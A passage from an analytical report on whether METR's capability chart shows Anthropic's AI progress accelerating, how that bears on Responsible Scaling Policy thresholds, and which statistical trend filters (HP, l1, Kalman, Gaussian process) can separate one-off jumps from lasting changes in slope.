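*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, presents a rival reading of METR's chart. The user dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart with different trend lines and different sets of models. One redrawn chart has a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Another starts the faster slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, because researchers need time to put a new model to use, and the ratio is then 1.69. These fits are informal and have no error bars,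 but they follow the points about as well as METR's line does.

The scores can't easily settle the matter, as a calculation shows. The recent pace on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies about 15.3 points a year before the break. The table gives the number of points above the old trend under METR's description and two alternatives, each with a jump just large enough to meet METR's line on the day of Mythos Preview.

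| Date | New slope since October 2025 (ratio 1.9) | Jump at Mythos, then a ratio of 1.63 | Jump at Mythos, old slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 April 2026 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 1 July 2026 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| 1 October 2026 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| 1 October 2027 | 27.4 | 21.4 | 7.1 |

By October 2026, the pure jump is 6.6 points below METR's line, more than three times the assumed noise in a single score, and several models were available by then. The jump with a smaller change of slope is only 2 points below the line, about the size of the noise. A year later, that gap would be 6 points, which should be detectable with a handful of new models.

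METR rejects a single jump as the full explanation, and the unreleased models are central to the case as thezvi presents it. With public models alone, one can argue that Mythos Preview was a jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. But the gap between the later internal models and the old trend keeps growing, which a single jump cannot explain. This argument works against the last column of the table but has little force against the column before it, where the gap also grows.

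Models from before Mythos Preview are more useful for distinguishing a jump from a change of pace. If the pace had changed in October 2025, Opus 4.6 should have been almost 5 points above the old trend in February. But Anthropic drew its trend line through Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 was still close to that line in April. This favours a jump but is not decisive, because fitting the line partly to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 moves it towards them and hides some of any early acceleration.

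The estimated rate also depends on the class of model. When dprkay left out the Mythos models and any model from the smaller Sonnet class that had an Opus counterpart, the recent slope was 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two slopes can't both continue for long, because the Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. One explanation is that the Opus models are catching up, since Anthropic could train them on the outputs of Mythos models. In that case, some of the Opus slope is temporary. dprkay doubts this is the full explanation, because Opus 5.5 and Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line.

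dprkay ends up nearer to METR than the figure of 1.63 suggests, guessing that the pace is now about twice the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would be a continuing acceleration, and a single ratio for the whole year would understate the current pace. dprkay also allows that the pattern may be noise that happens to match what people already expected. With this few models, both possibilities remain open.

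METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI's help with research, and that other factors probably played a part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR considers these answers very weak evidence.

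### Reasons the ratio may be too high

METR also estimated the slopes with models from all developers and got a ratio of 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between this ratio and the one for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores suggest, which would make the baseline too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the Anthropic-only ratio could better reflect real ability.

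Catching up could also raise Anthropic's ratio without any lasting change in how fast AI improves. In the half-yearly ECI series used earlier, an Anthropic model led in June 2024 and June 2026, and OpenAI models led on the three dates in between. A company that falls behind and then regains the lead must improve faster than the frontier for a while, even if the frontier advances at a constant pace.

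Infobae reports a related caveat from METR, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 18 points a year instead of 15.3, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. Epoch AI's index gives little reason to think the whole industry was slow in those years. Its frontier rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate, so starting the baseline earlier would probably raise the ratio. The caveat is more plausible for Anthropic, whose models were often behind the record.

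The AECI also covers only some kinds of work. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. According to Chan and Huamani, METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Epoch AI raised the same doubt about the 2024 speed-up.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that this selection makes benchmarks badly misleading about real work. Its main evidence is that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems complete inside the company at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that convert index points into weeks of autonomous work. It is weaker evidence against the slope ratio, because growth can fall short of an ambitious forecast and still be faster than it was a year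 earlier. The figures also come from a different company, and Naam notes that Anthropic has not released comparably detailed data, so outsiders cannot run the same test on the models METR assessed.

### Safety thresholds set at twice the old pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to the capabilities of its models, treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a "dramatic acceleration". Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold can therefore depend on the choice of trend line.

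METR (2026) had already criticised how Anthropic assessed this kind of risk, finding that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how employees used Anthropic's models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A slope ratio avoids both problems because it measures the pace of progress directly and does not depend on employees' estimates or on how much of the work AI does alone.

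In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

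In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time. After reading the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment that thezvi quotes that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appears to have been crossed already.

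The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a relative standard error of about 16%. Read as a probability distribution around 1.9, it implies a little over a one in three chance that the true ratio exceeds 2. A rule that applies only with 95% confidence that the ratio is above 2 would require a measured ratio of 2.6. A rule that applies unless there is 95% confidence that the ratio is below 2 would take effect at 1.5. An estimate of 1.9 triggers only the second rule, so a policy that specifies only "a factor of two" leaves the choice between them to whoever interprets the data.

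The factor also has two possible definitions. METR's slope ratio compares Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August statement as a comparison with how fast the research would go without AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses. Without that extra help, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so the help multiplies the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. Counting AI's contribution before October 2025 would raise this factor. The same company could therefore be above two on one definition and below two on the other.

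In a statement on 5 November, McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". The report is meant to cover the speed of progress inside the company, where Anthropic stands in relation to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and new steps on safety and security.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) calls for a common minimum threshold that outsiders can check, because companies word their thresholds differently and often rely on private tests. It starts from expected harm for dangers such as cyberattacks, but from the observed rate of progress for automated AI research, because that research could worsen many risks and has no single path to harm. The procedure is to measure progress, determine a baseline trend, and decide whether a new model breaks that trend. According to the paper, the resulting threshold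 covers the language Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already use.

The baseline can be a fixed period, such as March 2024 to October 2025, or it can move forward with time. A rolling baseline has the advantage of using recent models and tests, but an acceleration soon becomes part of the baseline and no longer stands out.

The next table shows this for two imaginary companies. The first doubles its pace in a single step when the fixed baseline ends. The second increases its pace by 30% every year. The ratio compares the latest year with either the two years before the first company's step (fixed) or the two years immediately before the latest year (rolling).

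| Years since the fixed baseline ended | Sudden doubling, fixed | Sudden doubling, rolling | 30% a year, fixed | 30% a year, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

With the rolling baseline, the sudden doubling reaches the threshold of two only briefly. After three years the ratio has returned to its earlier level, although the company is still moving twice as fast as before. The gradual acceleration never reaches the threshold, even when the yearly pace is more than three times the fixed baseline. The fixed baseline is better for a threshold that should respond to how quickly risks are growing.

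One-off jumps cause trouble for both kinds. If a jump adds 7 points in a year that would otherwise bring a gain of 15.3, that year's ratio rises to almost 1.5, and the ratio against a fixed baseline returns to 1 the following year. Waiting for that second year would separate a jump from a lasting change, but a safety threshold is supposed to give warning earlier, and even a real change of slope takes time to detect.

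A fixed baseline also makes any error in the chosen period permanent, so its definition needs to include more than two dates. In April 2026 Anthropic published two slopes for its trend up to Opus 4.6: 15.7 points a year alongside Mythos Preview and 13.6 alongside Opus 4.7. A current pace of 29 points a year is 1.8 times the first and 2.1 times the second, so whether it crosses the threshold depends on which slope is used. To prevent this, a developer would have to choose the list of models, the version of the index and the fitting method in advance, and recalculate the old scores whenever the benchmarks change.

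## Filters that allow for breaks and unequal noise

A safety threshold based on the pace of progress requires distinguishing a one-off jump from a lasting change in slope. The HP filter can't do this, because it smooths both into a gradual bend. It also gives every score the same weight, needs evenly spaced dates and assumes independent errors. Other methods relax each of these assumptions, but they need more data or more settings.

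### Straight segments with few kinks

Because the HP filter penalises the squares of slope changes, its trend bends a little everywhere. Kim, Koh and colleagues (2009), in *ℓ1 Trend Filtering*, proposed a penalty on the absolute size of the changes instead:

½ Σ(y_t − τ_t)² + λ Σ|τ_{t+1} − 2τ_t + τ_{t−1}|

Mathematicians call a sum of absolute values an ℓ1 norm, hence the name. Ten changes in slope of 0.1 now add as much as one change of 1, so spreading a change over many dates no longer lowers the penalty. The resulting trend consists of straight segments that meet at a few kinks.

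In the series 10, 16, 16, the slope changes by −6. The HP filter divides this change by 1 + 6λ, so some of it always remains. The ℓ1 filter reduces the size of the change by 6λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.5, the ℓ1 trend is 10.5, 15, 16.5, and with λ = 1 or more it is exactly the least-squares line, 11, 14, 17.

The HP penalty corresponds to a belief that slope changes follow a normal distribution, and the ℓ1 penalty to a belief that they follow a Laplace distribution, in which very small and very large changes are both more common. For the ℓ1 penalty, λ is the variance of the noise divided by the average absolute change in slope. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and the average absolute change in slope is 1 point per half-year, λ is 4.

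The next table applies the ℓ1 filter to the seven half-yearly ECI values used earlier. Slopes are in points per year.

| λ | Slope up to June 2024 | Slope after June 2024 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 or more | 13.3 | 13.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 1.5 |
| Same kink, no penalty | 6.8 | 15.9 | 2.3 |

When λ is between 2.3 and 6.4, the trend has one kink, at the end of June 2024. When λ is below 2.3, a second kink appears at the end of 2023. At λ = 4, the slopes before and after the kink are close to the first and last slopes of the HP trend with λ = 4 (10.2 and 14.6), but the whole change in slope happens at one date.

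The penalty also shrinks the change in slope. To undo this, Kim and colleagues suggest "polishing", or keeping the kink dates and refitting the segments by ordinary least squares. The last row shows the refitted slopes, which are close to the 8.3 and 15.5 points a year that Epoch AI got from its bent line.

However, a single kink at the end of 2023 fits better than one in June 2024, with a sum of squared errors of 14.3 instead of 20.7. The ℓ1 filter puts the kink in June because the slope then has to change by only 9 points a year instead of 16. Kim and colleagues describe their method as a quick substitute for finding the trend with the fewest kinks, since searching every combination of dates is impractical in a long series. With only seven values, an analyst can try every combination.

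The method is more useful with long series. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues with 1,000 observations and eight changes of slope, one value of λ gave seven kinks and a trend close to the true one, while a larger λ gave only four kinks. They also applied the method to 2,000 daily values of the S&P 500 and concluded that the ℓ1 trend was preferable to the HP trend only if one believes that the true trend consists of straight segments.

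ℓ1 trend filtering is known to produce false kinks. *How to monitor and mitigate stair-casing in l1 trend filtering* (2014) analyses when the method fails to find the true change points and offers a way to remove false ones. In *Multiple change point detection based on Hodrick-Prescott and l1 filtering method*, Liu (2025) tested the HP and ℓ1 filters as separate detectors on 1,000 simulated random walks of about 100 steps, with a constant average rise of 5 per step and shocks with a standard deviation of 5. None of the walks contained a change point, but the HP detector reported an average of 4.3 per series and the ℓ1 detector 5.7.

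In a second experiment, the average step switched from 5 to −5 and later back to 5. An ℓ1 detector limited to five candidates found each switch in 60% to 64% of the series, and the HP detector found each in about 49%. On average, 72% of the change points each detector reported were false. Limiting the ℓ1 detector to two candidates lowered this share to 56%, but it found each switch in only 42% to 44% of the series.

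The comparison between the two filters is unreliable because Liu chose λ for the HP detector using an incorrect formula. Liu gave the chance of at least one change point in an interval as 1 − μe^(−μ), where μ is the average number per interval. The correct formula is 1 − e^(−μ), because e^(−μ) is the chance of no change points, while μe^(−μ) is the chance of exactly one. With four change points in 100 dates, or 0.04 per date, Liu's formula gives 96% and the correct one gives 4%. The false alarms are still a useful warning, since these series were five to ten times as long as a typical AI frontier series.

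The ℓ1 filter doesn't solve the end-point problem either. With a large λ, the trend is the least-squares line, and any new observation off that line moves it. Kim and colleagues state that a new observation within a certain range extends the last segment and leaves the earlier trend unchanged, but this can't be true in general.

### A separate term for jumps

A trend made of connected segments can't jump. To allow for jumps, Kim and colleagues add a second component, w_t, which stays constant except at a few dates:

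½ Σ(y_t − τ_t − w_t)² + λ Σ|τ_{t+1} − 2τ_t + τ_{t−1}| + ρ Σ|w_t − w_{t−1}|

The new parameter ρ sets the penalty for a jump. *ℓ1 Adaptive Trend Filter via Fast Coordinate Descent* (2016) similarly extends the ℓ1 filter to handle level shifts and outliers, with penalty weights that depend on an earlier estimate.

The filter fits the steep rise in the ECI in late 2024 as a change in slope when ρ is large and λ is small, and as a jump with the opposite settings. The next table shows five simple trends fitted to the seven values by least squares without a penalty. The size of the jump is the gap between the two lines in December 2024.

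| Trend | Slope before | Slope after | Jump | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 13.3 | 13.3 | – | 49.8 |
| Jump in late 2024, same slope | 10.6 | 10.6 | 6.2 | 33.6 |
| Kink at the end of June 2024 | 6.8 | 15.9 | – | 20.7 |
| Kink at the end of 2023 | −1.3 | 15.0 | – | 14.3 |
| Jump in late 2024 and a new slope | 4.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 4.5 |

A jump alone explains less than a change of slope. Combining the two gives by far the best fit, but that model uses four coefficients and a chosen date to describe seven values, so a good fit is almost guaranteed.

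### Weighting scores by their precision

If some scores are more precise than others, each squared error should be divided by the variance of that score's noise, σ_t²:

Σ(y_t − τ_t)² / σ_t² + Σ(τ_{t+1} − 2τ_t + τ_{t−1})² / σ_v²

As before, σ_v² is the variance of the slope changes. When all scores are equally precise, this is the HP filter with λ = σ_ε² / σ_v². Otherwise the solution is τ = (W + D′D / σ_v²)⁻¹Wy, where W is the diagonal matrix of weights 1/σ_t².

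Take 10, 16, 16 again, with both variances equal to 1, which corresponds to λ = 1. If the last point has four times the variance of the others, the equations become

2τ_1 − 2τ_2 + τ_3 = 10

−2τ_1 + 5τ_2 − 2τ_3 = 16

τ_1 − 2τ_2 + 1.25τ_3 = 4

The solution is 10.6, 14.8 and 18.4, so the last trend value rises from 16.86 to 18.4. If the last point were even noisier, its trend value would be closer to 22, where the line through the first two points would end.

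| Variance of the last point | Last trend value | Growth in the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.86 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 18.40 | 3.60 |
| 16 | 20.36 | 4.91 |
| Unlimited | 22 | 6 |

The weighted trend relies less on the doubtful score and more on the assumption that growth changes slowly, so it is an improvement only if that assumption is true. If the true value is 20, the weighted estimate is off by 1.6 and the unweighted one by 3.1. If growth stopped and the true value is 16, the weighted estimate is off by 2.4 and the unweighted one by 0.9. Weighting can therefore hide a real break at the end of a series, where AI scores are often least precise.

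Published intervals provide a starting point for the weights. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide that the model would get about a sixth of o3's weight. Giving it a sixth of the weight of each of the four earlier record-setters since early 2025 raises the doubling time from 109 days, under equal weights, to 117 days.

If the filter weighted ECI scores only by their intervals, o1 would get nine times the weight of GPT-4, whose interval is three times as wide. Epoch AI also treats the scores of its anchor models as exact, so one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would get infinite weight, and the trend would have to pass through its score of 130.0 in June 2024. To avoid this, the filter needs a second variance for the differences between stronger and weaker releases, which remain however precisely the scores are measured. If these differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, o1 gets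 only 2.4 times GPT-4's weight, and the anchor models' weight is finite. But the analyst has to choose or estimate that standard deviation.

Weights based on published intervals don't help when a score is wrong for an unexpected reason. For these outliers, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the squared error with the Huber penalty, which equals u² when the error u is at most M in size and M(2|u| − M) when it is larger. With M = 2, an error of 10 points adds 36 to the total instead of 100. But the first model in a period of faster progress also looks like an outlier when it comes out. The Huber penalty would have reduced the influence of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, whether its score was a fluke or the start of a new trend.

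### Irregular dates and changing smoothness

A local linear trend model gives the level and the slope their own random shocks:

y_t = τ_t + ε_t

τ_{t+1} = τ_t + s_t + η_t

s_{t+1} = s_t + v_t

Poloni and Sbrana write the HP filter's model in the same form but without η_t. Adding this shock allows permanent changes in level. If v_t is always zero, the slope is constant and the trend is a random walk with drift.

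The Kalman filter estimates such a model one observation at a time. It forecasts the next trend value, compares the forecast with the new observation, and moves the estimate part of the way towards it. The fraction, called the gain, is

P / (P + σ_t²)

where P is the variance of the error in the forecast trend value and σ_t² is the variance of the new observation's noise.

For the observations 10, 16, 16, with η_t left out and the other variances equal to 1, the first two observations give a level of 16 and a slope of 6, so the forecast for the third date is 22. Its variance is 6, of which 5 comes from the noise in the first two observations and 1 from a possible change in slope. The gain is 6/(6 + 1) = 6/7, and the estimate is 22 − 6/7 × 6 = 16.86, the same as the HP filter's. If the third observation has a variance of 4 instead, the gain is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6 and the estimate is 18.4. The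 Kalman filter therefore needs no changes to handle unequal noise.

Irregular dates change only the forecast step. If the third observation arrives one period later than planned, the forecast is 28, and its variance is 18 because the slope has had more time to change. The gain rises from 86% to 95%, so the new observation gets more weight. An analyst who uses exact release dates doesn't need a half-yearly grid or repeated copies of GPT-4's score. But a long gap between records also shows that no model did better in the meantime, and a Kalman filter that uses only the records ignores this evidence because it treats the gap as missing data.

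The smoothness can also vary. If the variance of the slope change before the third observation is 4 instead of 1, perhaps because developers had just adopted a new training method, the gain is 9/10 and the estimate is 16.6. The higher variance is reasonable if the analyst chose it before seeing the scores. Raising the variance for autumn 2024 after seeing them would make a break more likely to appear there.

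The Kalman filter gives a filtered estimate for each date, using only the data up to that date. A second pass, running backwards, gives the smoothed estimate, which uses all the data.

| Date | Observation | Filtered | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10.86 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 14.29 |
| 3 | 16 | 16.86 | 16.86 |

In this model, a single pass of the one-sided HP filter gives the filtered values, and the ordinary HP filter gives the smoothed values. The two sets of values always agree at the last date. Liu and colleagues apply the one-sided filter repeatedly.

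The full model has three variances, one each for noise, changes in level and changes in slope, and any surprise could be any of the three. Telling them apart takes several later observations per surprise, because noise affects only one observation, a change in level shifts all later ones by the same amount, and a change in slope shifts them by a growing amount. Even with 289 quarters of US output, Hodrick's estimate of how much growth drifts was only 1.3 times its standard error.

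Gaussian processes are the continuous-time relative of these models. Instead of describing how the trend moves from one date to the next, the analyst specifies the covariance between its values at any two dates. If K holds these covariances for the dates in the data, Σ holds the covariances of the measurement errors, and the prior mean is zero, the estimated trend is

τ = K(K + Σ)⁻¹y

One choice of K gives the continuous version of the HP filter, whose solution is a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, as Kim and colleagues explain. Other choices lead to different forecasts. With a popular alternative, the covariance approaches zero as dates get further apart, so forecasts return to the prior mean. ECI forecasts would then fall unless the analyst first added a rising line to the mean.

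### Estimating items, index and trend together

Σ can also include errors that several models share, but the analyst has to know how large they are. These errors arise when researchers build the index. If the estimated difficulty of a new benchmark is wrong, the capability estimates for all the models tested mainly on that benchmark shift together. Suppose six recent models each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, plus a shared error with the same standard deviation. The standard error of their average is 2.2 points, but an analyst who leaves out the shared error would calculate 0.8.

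The solution in principle is to fit everything at once:

probability that model m answers item i correctly = σ(α_i × (C_m − D_i))

C_m = τ(d_m) + u_m

The first line is the item response model from the start of the report, applied to single questions instead of whole benchmarks. In the second, a model's capability equals the trend at its release date, d_m, plus u_m, the model's deviation above or below that trend. The equation y_t = τ_t + ε_t has no u_m term. Uncertainty about each item's difficulty then carries through to the trend and its slope.

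The drawback of a joint fit is that release dates influence the capability estimates, pulling those of unusual models towards the trend. If measurement errors and deviations from the trend both have a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that scores 5.8 points above a known trend gets an estimated deviation of only 2.9. Ho and colleagues left dates out of their fit, as did Nguyen and Fithian, so their models don't assume any growth over time. A joint fit loses that advantage, so it makes sense to also publish estimates fitted without dates.

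Little published work seems to estimate items, index and trend together on AI data. Nguyen and Fithian come close with a model that jointly estimates the abilities of AI systems and the difficulties of METR's tasks. In the model, tasks within each of the 79 task families share part of their difficulty. The model also allows for similarity between repeated runs. When a system attempted a task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

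After rescaling, the abilities from this model are almost identical to the log time horizons from a simpler METR-style fit, so estimating tasks and abilities together leaves the exponential trend largely intact. The model doesn't test the trend's slope or estimate when a break occurred, because Nguyen and Fithian use release dates only for plotting.

The main obstacle for the ECI is that results for individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues used average scores. They call question-level data a promising direction and suggest that methods from time-series analysis could reduce the false alarms in their test for accelerations. *Position* (2025), a paper about the theory behind AI evaluations, points to models from education research in which a learner's ability changes over time. These education models would need some adaptation, because a released AI model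 usually stays fixed while the frontier moves.

Several series can also share one estimate of when the pace changed. Kim and colleagues describe a version of the ℓ1 filter that penalises slope changes in all series jointly, so that kinks tend to fall on the same dates. Applying it to separate indices for mathematics, programming and other subjects could help show whether the 2024 speed-up was general, although the penalty itself makes shared dates more likely. Poloni and Sbrana extend the HP filter to several series with correlated noise. With four series, their model has 20 variances and covariances to estimate, and they warn that small samples can produce impossible estimates, such as negative variances.

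### Ten to twenty frontier points

Joint estimation uses thousands of answers, but most of them only improve the measurement of each model. Even if every model's capability were known exactly, the trend would still depend on ten to twenty frontier models and an assumption about how much models released at the same time differ in capability.

The HP filter makes one strong assumption, that slopes change gradually, and needs one setting. An ℓ1 filter with jumps needs two settings, a local linear trend model needs three variances, and a Gaussian process needs a covariance function. With so few points, the data can't determine these choices, so whether the result is a jump, a kink or a gradual bend depends largely on the analyst's expectations.

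The five simple trends fitted to the seven ECI values above project a record for December 2026 of between 165.3 (a jump with an unchanged slope) and 171.1 (a kink in June 2024). The gap of about 6 points equals five months of progress at the recent pace. A record near either end of this range would favour some of the trends over others. A record near 168 would fit both the straight line, which projects 167.9, and the jump with a new slope, which projects 168.5, even though the straight line has no change in pace since 2023 and the other trend has a threefold increase.
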